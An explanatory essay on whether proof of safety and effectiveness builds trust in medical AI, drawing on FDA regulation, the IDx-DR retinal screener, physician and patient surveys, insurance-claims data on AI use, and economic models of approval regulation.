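# Does proof of safety and effectiveness make people trust medical AI?

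## The claim that trust in medical AI depends on proof

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from patient data and applies them in care, such as by reading a scan or predicting which patients on a ward will get worse. In the United States, many of these tools need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell. The agency had authorized almost 1,000 devices that contain AI by January 2025, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf, 2025). Patients and clinicians can still doubt the output of an authorized tool. Many doctors, regulators and researchers think people will trust these tools only when their makers have proved them safe and effective, to the standard that drugs and devices already have to meet.

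One of the best-known of these devices, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes and a leading cause of preventable blindness among working-age adults. The FDA announced on 11 April 2018 that the company IDx could market it. A doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes with a specific camera model and uploads the pictures to a server, and the software returns one of two results, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. If the software finds retinopathy beyond the mild stage, it tells the doctor to send the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, it advises another screening in a year (American College of Physicians, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018). No clinician has to interpret the photographs. In an announcement carried by the University of Iowa Research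 Park (2018), IDx called IDx-DR the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA had authorized.

A patient who gets the negative result won't notice anything that tells her in time whether it is correct, because the disease can progress for a long time without symptoms. Her doctor can look at the photograph, but few primary care doctors read retinal photographs well enough to catch an error, which is much of the reason for having the tool. The doctor does know that the company tested the software on 900 primary care patients and that the FDA reviewed the results. It is an open question whether that knowledge is why either of them believes the answer, or whether they would believe it anyway.

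### Trusting a machine and relying on one

Trust is the willingness to depend on something one cannot fully check, in the expectation that it will perform well. The patient who goes home and books next year's photograph trusts IDx-DR in this sense. The definition follows a model of trust in organizations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* describes the model as a prominent basis for research on trust in automation and AI. In the model, trust requires risk, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman use the word "confidence" for cases where a person has nothing to lose.

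Trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that expectation, whatever people feel about it. This can be hard to judge from outside. When researchers ran seven retinal screening algorithms on the same images from two US Veterans Affairs centers, the algorithms' sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they caught) ranged from about 51% to 86%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. A patient being screened could not tell the best algorithm from the worst.

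Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the tool actually performs. A doctor with calibrated trust would rely far more on the best of those seven algorithms than on the worst. Too little trust leads people to avoid a useful system and too much leads them to misuse it, a distinction that *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* takes from earlier work on automation.

Reliance means using a tool or acting on its output, which people can do with little trust in it. A doctor whose clinic has adopted IDx-DR may privately doubt its referrals but follow them because the clinic expects it. Figures on how many doctors use AI measure reliance and are not a direct measure of trust.

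Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine. Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can only rely on one. He compares a burglar who counts on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday with a patient in chronic pain who counts on the GP who has supported him for 15 years. Both predict what somebody else will do, but only the patient trusts. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley surveys, the burglar does not trust the homeowner because he has no belief in her goodwill and could hardly blame her for staying at home. Software has no goodwill and cannot bear blame. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people hold the designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible. Hatherley concludes that a patient may rely on retinal software, as one relies on the sun to rise, but that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a conceptual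 mistake.

One reply drops the requirement of goodwill and defines trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control. This attitude requires nothing specifically human of the tool, and it suits a physician who uses a prediction to support a decision. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that even if Hatherley is right about the word "trust," little follows, because people mostly care whether the algorithm is accurate and consistent. Mainz compares complaining that an algorithm is not trustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car does not love its owner back.

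The dispute has limited bearing on the question of proof, because Hatherley confines his argument to trust between persons and expressly sets aside trust in institutions. His argument doesn't rule out trust in the FDA, for example. A patient who accepts the negative result because the FDA reviewed the software is trusting an agency staffed by people, who can be careless and whom she can blame.

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, use the same distinction to argue that governments and companies should stop trying to raise public trust in medical AI, because trust leaves people exposed to firms that have given them little reason for it. They cite as a warning care.data, an English scheme to reuse patients' primary care records for research and other purposes, which collapsed after officials failed to take seriously the public's worries about privacy and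 commercial use. They think the public instead needs enforceable law that makes it reasonable to rely on medical AI. If that regulation works, the technology and its makers may earn trust as a result. Like the advocates of proof, they give regulators a central role, but their aim is to make reliance reasonable rather than to raise trust.

### What "safe and effective" means

"Safe" and "effective" have legal meanings that differ from their everyday ones. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings. A device is effective when, under the same conditions, it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population. The FDA's guidance *PMA Clinical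 Studies* uses the same wording for effectiveness.

A safe device can therefore do harm. With retinal software, the likely harms are a missed case that goes untreated for a year and a referral the patient did not need. A regulator has to weigh both against the benefit of finding disease that nobody would otherwise have found. The findings also apply to particular conditions of use. A trial in primary care offices with one camera provides little evidence of how well the same software works in a mobile clinic with a different camera.

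The legal standard also allows evidence of varying strength. A manufacturer may submit any evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence," which ranges from well-controlled investigations to well-documented case histories and excludes isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinion. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, although the agency may accept other kinds. People who ask for proof "to the standard of a drug" are usually asking for well-controlled investigations.

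The FDA *clears* a device when the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and only a small percentage of these applications need clinical data, according to the FDA's advice to consumers. It *approves* a device only when there is sufficient valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances* calls the application for approval its most stringent type.

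IDx-DR took another route, De Novo classification, which is for novel devices of low to moderate risk. Headlines still called this an "approval," and the trade journal Retinal Physician uses "approval" and "clearance" for the same three retinal tools. If specialists blur the terms, we can hardly expect patients to distinguish them, and a patient who hears "FDA approved" may assume the device went through a trial like those for drugs, which the law never required.

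### The argument in four steps

The case for proof is an argument from analogy, and it runs as follows.

1. Patients and most clinicians cannot judge a medical technology for themselves.
2. For drugs and devices, independently reviewed evidence supplied the assurance they lacked, and trust followed.
3. AI used in patient care is like drugs and devices in the relevant ways.
4. So showing that medical AI meets the same standard will raise trust in it.

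The premise about judgment holds better for patients than for clinicians, and how well it holds for clinicians can vary within a single product. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program that sorts chest x-rays. It writes a complete report on the films it classes as normal, with no radiologist involved, and forwards the rest to physicians. In a test on roughly 10,000 Finnish x-rays, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, meaning that it missed about two of every thousand abnormal films and forwarded nearly two thirds of the healthy ones. A radiologist can check the program's judgment on the films it forwards, but the hospital has to trust it on the films it reports alone.

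Patients who cannot judge the technology can also base their trust on something other than evidence. In the interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients connected their trust in the AI with good treatment they had previously received from healthcare staff. When asked about a diagnostic program, one patient talked about his hernia operation and his new knee. This kind of trust depends on the clinician, who then needs her own reason to trust the tool.

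The historical premise includes the causal claim that reviewed evidence produced the trust people now have in medicines. But drugs also became familiar over the same decades, and doctors people already trusted prescribed them, which may explain some of that trust. Few patients read trials, so review by an agency reassures them only as far as they trust the agency. Proof therefore moves the need for trust from the product to the reviewer. This may be a great improvement, since one reviewer can vouch for thousands of products, but it makes trust in all of them depend on the reviewer's reputation.

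Regulators seem least sure of the premise that AI is like a drug. The federal rules require a well-controlled investigation to use a device "standardized in its composition or design and performance." A pill easily fits that description. Warraich and colleagues note that traditional medical products stay largely the same wherever they are used, while many AI models need repeated evaluation in the places that use them. They write that this work "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme."

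Even if we grant all three premises, they don't establish the conclusion, because it is a prediction about people's attitudes. For evidence to affect the trust of the patient with the negative eye result, someone has to tell her that it exists, and she has to care. The conclusion also assumes that the tool turns out to be safe and effective. Good evidence that a tool is unsafe or ineffective should lower trust in it, and anyone who wants calibrated trust should welcome that result as much as the opposite one.

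### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

"For doctors to trust and use these tools, they must be safe, effective," said John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, the largest organization of US doctors, in the association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). He added that they must also be used responsibly. Taken literally, his statement requires the tools to be safe and effective, whether or not anyone has shown that they are. In the survey released with it, 88% of the physicians called robust validation of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption, which is closer to a demand for proof.

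Warraich and colleagues, FDA officials who included then-commissioner Robert Califf, apply the claim to whole industries. They argue that strong oversight protects regulated products over the long run "by maintaining a high grade of public trust in the regulated space" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*). A company might resent the cost of a trial, but it gains from selling in a market where buyers assume that products have been checked.

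Khozin draws the drug analogy most plainly, in *AI in Drug Development*. AI products that promise clinical benefit, Khozin writes, "must meet the same evidence standards as therapeutic interventions," which for most of them means randomized controlled trials, studies that assign patients by chance to care with or without the tool. Products that make bolder claims should be tested more comprehensively. Khozin expects such trials to build trust among oncologists, but also gives a reason for them that has little to do with trust, which is that insurers want evidence before they pay. A hospital might well adopt a proven tool for the reimbursement while its doctors remain unconvinced.

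One concern about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is that careless claims will erode trust in the field. Some publications have used the term "randomized controlled trial" for experiments on simulated cases, and busy readers who stop at the abstract may mistake an exploratory result for clinical proof. If hospitals then act on it and patients are harmed, confidence in medical AI could suffer for years, including confidence in tools that work. The proposed remedy is full clinical trials for uses that directly affect patient safety and lighter validation for the rest.

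"People will not trust medical AI until it is proved" can mean at least three things. Proof may be necessary for trust, so that people withhold trust without it. It may be sufficient, so that people trust the AI once it is proved. Or it may be one influence among several, which raises trust somewhat but competes with a doctor's recommendation, past experience, price and the opinions of relatives. Advocates tend to argue for the third claim but word it as one of the first two. Whyte's "must" makes safety and effectiveness a necessary condition, yet the physicians in the same survey ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory actions that would build their trust. Khozin makes a hedged version of the necessity claim, that AI without rigorous validation is unlikely to gain wide adoption.

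Starke and colleagues convened a panel of 18 experts from medicine, philosophy, computer science and other fields, who concluded that several factors influence trust. The panel regards regulation and technical design as critical, but expects communication and good experiences with the systems to matter most to users' trust. This is considered opinion rather than measurement. Starke and colleagues also cite findings that physicians do not necessarily mind an AI system they cannot explain if it has been properly validated, so the panel does not dismiss evidence. *Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI, likewise describes metrics and checklists as useful but argues against treating them as sufficient signs of trustworthiness.

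The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an old reason to doubt both strong readings. In a passage that *In AI We Trust* quotes, she observes that being trustworthy is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for gaining trust, since deceivers can win it and honest people can fail to. Advocates of proof can answer that people misplace their trust because they cannot see who deserves it, and that public evidence would let them see. This is a fair answer, but it defends proof as a means to *calibrated* trust and leaves open whether people in fact wait for proof before they trust. Much of what advocates write could be read either as a forecast that people will withhold trust until the proof is in or as advice that they should, and the advice can be sound even if nobody follows it.

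The forecast could be wrong, and different evidence would disprove each of its two strong readings. If proof were sufficient for trust, well-proven tools would not go unused or distrusted. Khozin concedes that clearance has not necessarily led to wide adoption, and attributes this to the lower standard of evidence for clearance. That may be right, but one can always say that a neglected tool's evidence was not strong enough. The claim that proof is necessary is easier to disprove. It is false if large numbers of patients and doctors already rely on AI that nobody has shown to be safe and effective, unless they rely on it without trusting it.

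## Whether patients and doctors wait for proof before using AI

Most American doctors already use AI in their work. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians could name at least one use of AI in their own practice, up from 38% in 2023. The association surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. It reports the share using AI as 81%, about double that of 2023, but this includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, so only the 72% compares directly with the 2023 figure. The association also lengthened its list of possible uses from 15 to 17, which may account for a little of the rise.

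Surveys of businesses give a much lower figure. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* reports that 8.3% of US health care firms used AI in 2025, a smaller share than in finance or education. This counts businesses that reported using AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. A one-doctor office counts as much as a hospital chain, and an owner may not think to include a doctor who looks up a guideline with a chatbot. The data also stop in May 2025, months before the AMA's survey. The two figures can both be right if many doctors started using AI without their employer buying it.

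### What doctors use AI for

Doctors mostly use AI to work with text. The AMA asked physicians which uses of AI they had adopted in their practice, and these were the most common answers.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
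| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors can check the AI's work on most of these tasks. A doctor can compare a draft visit note with her memory of the visit before signing it, so she depends on the tool only for whatever she doesn't check. Summaries of research are harder to classify. A doctor who asks a chatbot for the standard treatment of an uncommon infection may well act on the answer, and checking it properly would mean reading the literature she hoped to avoid. The use of AI to summarize research tripled in two years. Such software can reach doctors without FDA review because US law exempts some decision-support software.

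Hospitals have adopted AI just as fast. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a survey that 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use, at 73%, was software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. As late as 2023, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, noted that language-model tools for taking notes and answering questions still lacked clinical validation and regulation. Some validation studies have probably appeared since then, but hospitals would have had very little time to see outcome trials of the kind expected of a drug before buying the software.

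So proof is not necessary for use, but the survey is weaker evidence about whether doctors trust the AI they use. In the survey, 76% of physicians said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023, which suggests that they expect it to perform well. But 40% said they were equally excited and concerned about it. Someone who thinks trust requires proof could fairly reply that these doctors rely on AI for work they can check and reserve their trust for tools that have earned it.

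### What doctors say they need

When the AMA asked physicians to rate 21 possible conditions for adopting AI, 70% said it was very important that their own practice or hospital and their records vendor assure data privacy. Validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, came next at 66%. If we include physicians who gave the second-highest rating, validation leads privacy by 88% to 86%. By either measure, these conditions mattered far more to physicians than a recommendation from the leaders in their practice or specialty (48%) or use by colleagues they know (44%).

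This is somewhat weaker evidence of a demand for proof than it appears. Respondents could rate a condition as important without giving anything up, and a majority rated all but two of the 21 as important. The item on validation also combined the study, who vouched for it, and the monitoring afterwards, so a physician who ticked it may have cared mainly about one of these.

However, most of the same physicians already use AI. They may believe that somebody has validated the tools they have, want validation only for tools that do riskier work, or have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. The survey can't separate these explanations. Other answers suggest that evidence is the most common need, but not the main need of most doctors. Physicians could pick two things that would most help them evaluate or implement an AI tool. A third chose clinical evidence, a quarter chose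 a step-by-step implementation guide, and nearly as many chose access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with the tool. When a smaller group of 422 was asked what kind of evidence they look for, half picked peer-reviewed literature and 40% picked US clinical trials.

### Patients who ask chatbots

Patients have also started using AI without waiting for proof, mainly through consumer chatbots, which companies can offer to the public without first running a clinical trial. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health. KFF (2026) then polled 2,480 adults between 7 and 31 May and found that 20% used AI tools for health information at least weekly, up from 13% in June 2024.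 The share who never did fell from 63% to 41%.

In a KFF poll, 69% of US adults who had asked AI about their physical health said they trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. The users who trust it make up about 20% of all US adults. We can't tell from the poll whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. If use does produce some of the trust, then a good part of public trust in medical AI comes from ordinary experience rather than from trials.

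Gallup found recent users more divided, with about a third trusting AI's health information, a third distrusting it and a third taking neither side. Part of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters classed lukewarm answers, since KFF counted "a fair amount" as trust. In Gallup's polling, many people used AI for health information even though they said they distrusted it.

People's reasons for using AI help explain why they don't wait for proof. Nearly two thirds of users told KFF that wanting quick information was a major reason, and 41% wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Some of these users would get no advice at all if they waited for AI to be proved, so asking everyone to wait assumes an alternative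 that they don't have.

Belief in the chatbot's accuracy plays a smaller role. Only 18% said a major reason for using it was that the information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them, although 65% called this at least a minor reason. Many users also followed up later with a doctor or other provider, including 58% of those who asked about physical health and 42% of those who asked about mental health.

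These users don't seem to think they can judge the answers well. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false in health advice from AI, compared with 80% for a doctor's advice and 61% for social media. People need some way of noticing AI's mistakes to know how much to trust it, and more than four in ten adults weren't confident they had one.

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) polled 1,007 adults from 16 to 20 January 2026 and announced that 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. This is hard to reconcile with KFF's finding a few weeks later that only 32% had sought any health advice from AI in the past year, especially as both polls drew on the same company's panel of respondents. The 51% may describe only people who use AI for health, in which case about half of those users have made a health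 decision they considered important without consulting a professional.

### AI that the patient did not choose

People choose whether to open a chatbot, but they usually aren't asked whether a hospital should run software on their scans, and they are more wary of that. In the same January poll, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center found that 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, attributed the drop to a normal hype cycle and expected openness to recover over the next two to five years.

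The FDA kept authorizing AI devices throughout the fall, which is weak evidence against the idea that authorization brings trust. Few patients follow the agency's list, and none of the pollster's published questions covered whether people knew of any authorized tool. Still, the fall suggests that a growing number of authorized devices does not reassure the public by itself. The use of chatbots for health rose over the same period, so use and public approval can move in opposite directions.

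Survey answers vary a great deal with the question. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, reported that only one in four Americans is comfortable with their doctor using AI. Six weeks later, Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reported that most Americans are comfortable with AI weighing in on their care as long as human oversight remains. That condition probably matters a lot. If so, many patients are reassured by having a person who can overrule the AI, and no trial of the AI alone can provide that reassurance.

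### Authorized tools that few doctors use

If proof of safety and effectiveness is enough to earn trust, doctors should trust, and presumably use, tools that have passed review. Insurance claims offer one way to measure use. When a US clinic bills for a service, it enters a standard code, and some codes exist only for procedures that use AI. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims filed between January 2018 and June 2023 for such codes. They found 16 AI procedures that clinics could bill for, and only four of these had more than 1,000 claims. A test that calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan had 67,306 claims, retinal screening for diabetes had 15,097, and two procedures had none.

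Those counts are early, as the codes for 15 of the 16 procedures were created only since 2021. They also miss a lot of use, because radiologists often bill for AI under the ordinary code for reading a scan, and a hospital may get AI bundled with an x-ray machine and bill nothing for it. The low counts therefore show that the tools with their own codes had a slow start, but not that authorized AI in general goes unused.

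More recent data show that use grew fast from a very low level. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 16 million adults with commercial insurance. Doctors used AI software that had its own billing code 335 times in 2018 and 6,939 times in 2023. Over the whole period they used it for 8,272 patients, or about one in 1,900 of the adults, and the heart test made up three quarters of all uses.

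Retinal screening is a good test of whether proof is enough to get medical AI used, because its evidence is better than that for many AI devices. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, went through a trial in primary care and an FDA review, and clinics have had a billing code since 2021. Yet *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a study in which clinics used AI retinal exams 58 times per 100,000 patients with diabetes in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. The study used records of nearly five million patients with diabetes at 62 US health care organizations, which are not a representative sample of the country. Wu and colleagues found that claims for retinal AI climbed steeply over much of the same period, but the totals were tiny in both sources.

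Khozin's defense, that doctors ignore cleared AI because clearance demands too little evidence, doesn't fit this case well. The defense could still hold if the only sufficient evidence were a trial showing that screened patients keep more of their sight. But that is a much stricter standard than advocates usually set for a screening tool, and it would leave very few products on which to test the claim that proof is sufficient for trust.

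### Payment and workflow

Doctors can trust a tool and still not use it, so low use is evidence that proof isn't enough to create trust only if nothing else explains it. Payment is the most obvious other explanation. Wu and colleagues found that in 2021 Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, paid $45.36 for an AI retinal exam, while private insurers paid a median of $127.81. They cite an analysis arguing that clinics may lose money on every patient they screen this way. Medicare set a rate of $930.34 for the heart test, which is the one of the two that spread. Two products are too few to establish a rule, and the heart test also had a head start of about three years on billing.

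Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports on a study of 83,392 claims that radiologists submitted to Medicare for AI services between 2018 and 2023. Medicare refused 52.6% of them, and in 2023 it paid only about a third. Radiologists still submitted 53,586 claims that year, up from 1,507 in 2018, so payment alone presumably doesn't determine whether they use AI. The researchers could not see why Medicare refused particular claims, so some refusals may reflect billing errors that clinics later learned to avoid.

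The retinal study also covers an older remote service, in which a clinic photographs the retina and sends the picture to a person elsewhere to read. This service needs a camera, a room and someone to take the picture, just as the AI exam does. Between 2021 and 2023, its use nearly tripled while use of the AI exam stayed flat, so those shared needs can't explain the difference. According to Hutton, the researchers point to cost, low awareness, trouble fitting the software into existing systems, and the need for FDA approval of the software for particular cameras. Because of that last requirement, the review meant to reassure doctors can also limit where they may use the tool. Distrust of the AI could explain part of the gap too, but billing codes don't record it.

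A hospital's use of AI is closely tied to its records supplier. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic, the market-leading electronic health records system, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use predictive or generative AI than hospitals with other systems. Hospitals in a multi-hospital group were 24 points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI and 16 points more likely to use generative AI. These estimates adjust for hospital size, operating margin and several other traits. Hospitals that got AI from their records vendor also reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than those that did not.

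The most likely reason is convenience, since a vendor can add a feature to software the staff already use. Hospital managers may also trust a vendor because they have worked with it for years, rather than because of proof, and so not look for evidence on each new feature. The survey did not ask managers for their reasons.

Budgets and integration with hospital IT seem to hinder European adopters too. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of users of radiology AI with the CE mark, the European counterpart to US authorization, in which these were the main obstacles.

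### Diagnosis compared with note-taking

Several survey results suggest that proof may still be necessary for trust where a mistake could do the most harm. In the AMA survey, 17% of physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, compared with 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. About two thirds of physicians were happy for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects, but 49% would rarely or never want patients using it to interpret pathology results. Patients seem to make a similar distinction. In the earlier wave of the Ohio poll, 70% of people were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment, while 52% were open to AI as part of their care (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 2024).

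Richwine and colleagues found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict how inpatients would fare, 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments, while 34% used it to write discharge summaries and 26% to summarize charts when a patient moved to other care. If hospitals demanded proof in proportion to risk, fewer should use AI to recommend treatments than to do this kind of paperwork, but more do. However, "use" in this survey could mean one ward or one pilot, and the survey didn't ask how often staff followed the recommendations. Predictive tools have also been around for much longer than tools that write text, so hospitals have had more time to acquire them.

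Some doctors also do not use AI for diagnosis because they have no need for it or have not started yet. A psychiatrist, for example, writes notes like every other doctor but has little use for software that reads scans. Among physicians who considered a given use relevant to their practice, the AMA found that 45% were already using AI for diagnosis or expected to by the end of 2026. That is still below the 64% for chart summaries, but far above the 17% in the table.

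Many diagnostic tools have been through FDA review, while software that drafts notes usually has not, so the kind of AI with more proof behind it has fewer users among doctors. This could mean that proof does little to increase use, or that doctors want more proof for diagnosis than they have seen so far. The comparison can't settle which, because the tasks also differ in risk and in how easily a doctor can check the result. A better test would compare two tools for the same task with different evidence behind them, which is closer to what the experiments on trust try to do.

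Doctors probably ask for more evidence when a mistake would be serious and hard to spot, though the surveys are only consistent with this and don't show it. But people clearly don't wait for proof before using AI for note-taking and summaries.

### Privacy, liability and the institution behind the tool

Some of the mistrust in these surveys has little to do with whether the tool works. In KFF's February poll, 77% of adults worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. The company behind an accurate chatbot could still leak or sell a diagnosis. But many people share such information despite the worry. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, and 65% of those who uploaded it said they were concerned about its privacy. People's stated concern about privacy predicts their behavior about as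 poorly as their stated demand for validation does.

Doctors worry more about privacy when an AI tool comes from outside their institution. The AMA found that 71% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using outside tools, against 42% for tools that their institution provided or sponsored. Evidence about accuracy would not obviously explain this gap. The hospital's contract with the supplier might explain it, or doctors' belief that the hospital would share the blame.

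Liability concerns who pays when a tool that generally works makes a mistake. The two leading retinal systems, both authorized by the FDA, catch about 87% and 96% of cases of disease beyond the mild stage, according to Hutton, so both will miss some patients. A doctor can learn from the evidence how often a system misses cases, but she also wants to know whether a court will hold her responsible when it does. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. Clear liability rules had the best average rank, at 3.0, and 31% of physicians ranked them first.

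This ranking shows that proof would leave one of doctors' main worries, liability, in place, but it doesn't show that they care more about lawsuits than about safety, as is sometimes claimed. Monitoring after a tool is on sale came close behind liability at 3.4, and more oversight of AI devices by bodies such as the FDA came third at 3.6. Three of the top four actions concerned some form of oversight, so the physicians who wanted it had to divide their first choices among several options. Some physicians may also want proof partly as legal protection, since a doctor who follows a well-tested tool has a better defense than one who follows an untested one.

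Patients also raise the question of who answers for mistakes. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports accountable healthcare professionals as one of its three themes. In *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, a commentary on a review of qualitative studies, Jackson (2026) lists patients' concerns, including data security, AI whose workings nobody can see, the accountability of health systems, fair access and the loss of human workers. The list does not include the absence of clinical trials. The concern about hidden workings comes closest to a concern about trials, since patients might accept a good trial in place of an explanation.

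Many patients also distrust the organization that would use the tool. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which only a third of Americans had confidence in the US health care system. It also describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare by the families of two elderly patients who died. They allege that the company used a faulty AI tool with a 90% error rate to deny patients necessary care, and kept using it because so few people appeal. If the allegation is true, better evidence would have revealed the tool's errors, but the families mainly object to how the company used it.

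Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023 for *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 65.8% had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. After adjustment for age, income, education and other factors, people with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI. The odds were about a third lower for people who had experienced discrimination while seeking care.

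The first result is partly unsurprising, because people who trust a hospital in general tend to trust it on particular matters. That doesn't explain the finding about discrimination as easily. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference, but Nong and Platt measured that knowledge with a single true-or-false question about whether AI tools can make treatment recommendations to doctors. The question didn't test whether people knew that a particular tool had passed a trial, so we can infer little from the result about how patients would respond to evidence. The survey also took place before most hospitals had adopted generative AI, and because people were surveyed only once, it can't show whether fairer treatment would lead them to trust a hospital's AI more.

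## Why approval made drugs and devices trusted

Most people take a prescribed medicine without asking whether it works. Advocates of proving medical AI safe and effective attribute this to the laws that make companies test drugs before selling them. Their explanation is based on an economic theory about goods whose quality the buyer cannot see.

### Hidden quality

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the problem through the example of used cars. The seller knows the car's faults, but the buyer sees only the price. In Akerlof's numerical version, cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell, and the average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to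 0.75, owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average remaining car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs, so nobody buys one.

The owner of a bad car soon finds out, but a patient who recovers after taking a pill can't tell whether the pill worked, because many illnesses pass without treatment. The patient with the negative eye result has much the same difficulty.

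Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. Government approval is another, but hidden quality alone doesn't prove that a country needs it. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger modeled competitive markets in which buyers know less than sellers and concluded that a minimum quality standard may or may not benefit society.

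### How a regulator's veto could create confidence

In the working paper *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009; later version published in a journal in 2010), Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff argue that approval works largely by making companies produce information. For this, the regulator needs the power to require testing before sale and the power to keep a product off the market.

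In their model, a firm and a regulator are both unsure how good a new product is, but the firm knows more. The regulator approves the product only if its expected quality is above a certain threshold. The firm would accept a lower threshold, so the two disagree only about where to set it.

Suppose, in this model, that a firm's early work suggests its drug helps 2 patients in 6, or 33%, and the regulator requires 35%. In an open market the firm would start selling at once, because another test costs money. Under the veto it has to test. One more success turns 2 in 6 into 3 in 7, or 43%, which is enough for approval. A weaker drug that starts at 1 in 6 reaches only 2 in 7 (29%) after one success, and needs another to reach 3 in 8 (37.5%). The regulator sees the test results but not the firm's starting estimate, so it will approve some weak drugs and reject some good ones. Even so, the veto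 leads to more testing than the firm would have paid for on its own.

In the model, each person uses one product at a time, learns from experience how good it is, and switches when the best alternative looks sufficiently better. People lose something by abandoning a product, so they hesitate to switch to one they know little about. Testing reduces uncertainty about the alternatives, so people move to better products sooner. Carpenter and colleagues show that a tested product can win users even from an untested rival that looks slightly better at the outset. They also argue that a little early information helps a lot, because the first data about a product reduce uncertainty the most.

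This is what they mean by "confidence," and it doesn't depend on the regulator catching dangerous products. They conclude that approval would bring important benefits even if it made products no safer. However, the model predicts use, which is reliance rather than trust. It would also fit patients who don't particularly trust drugs but take them because the odds look good.

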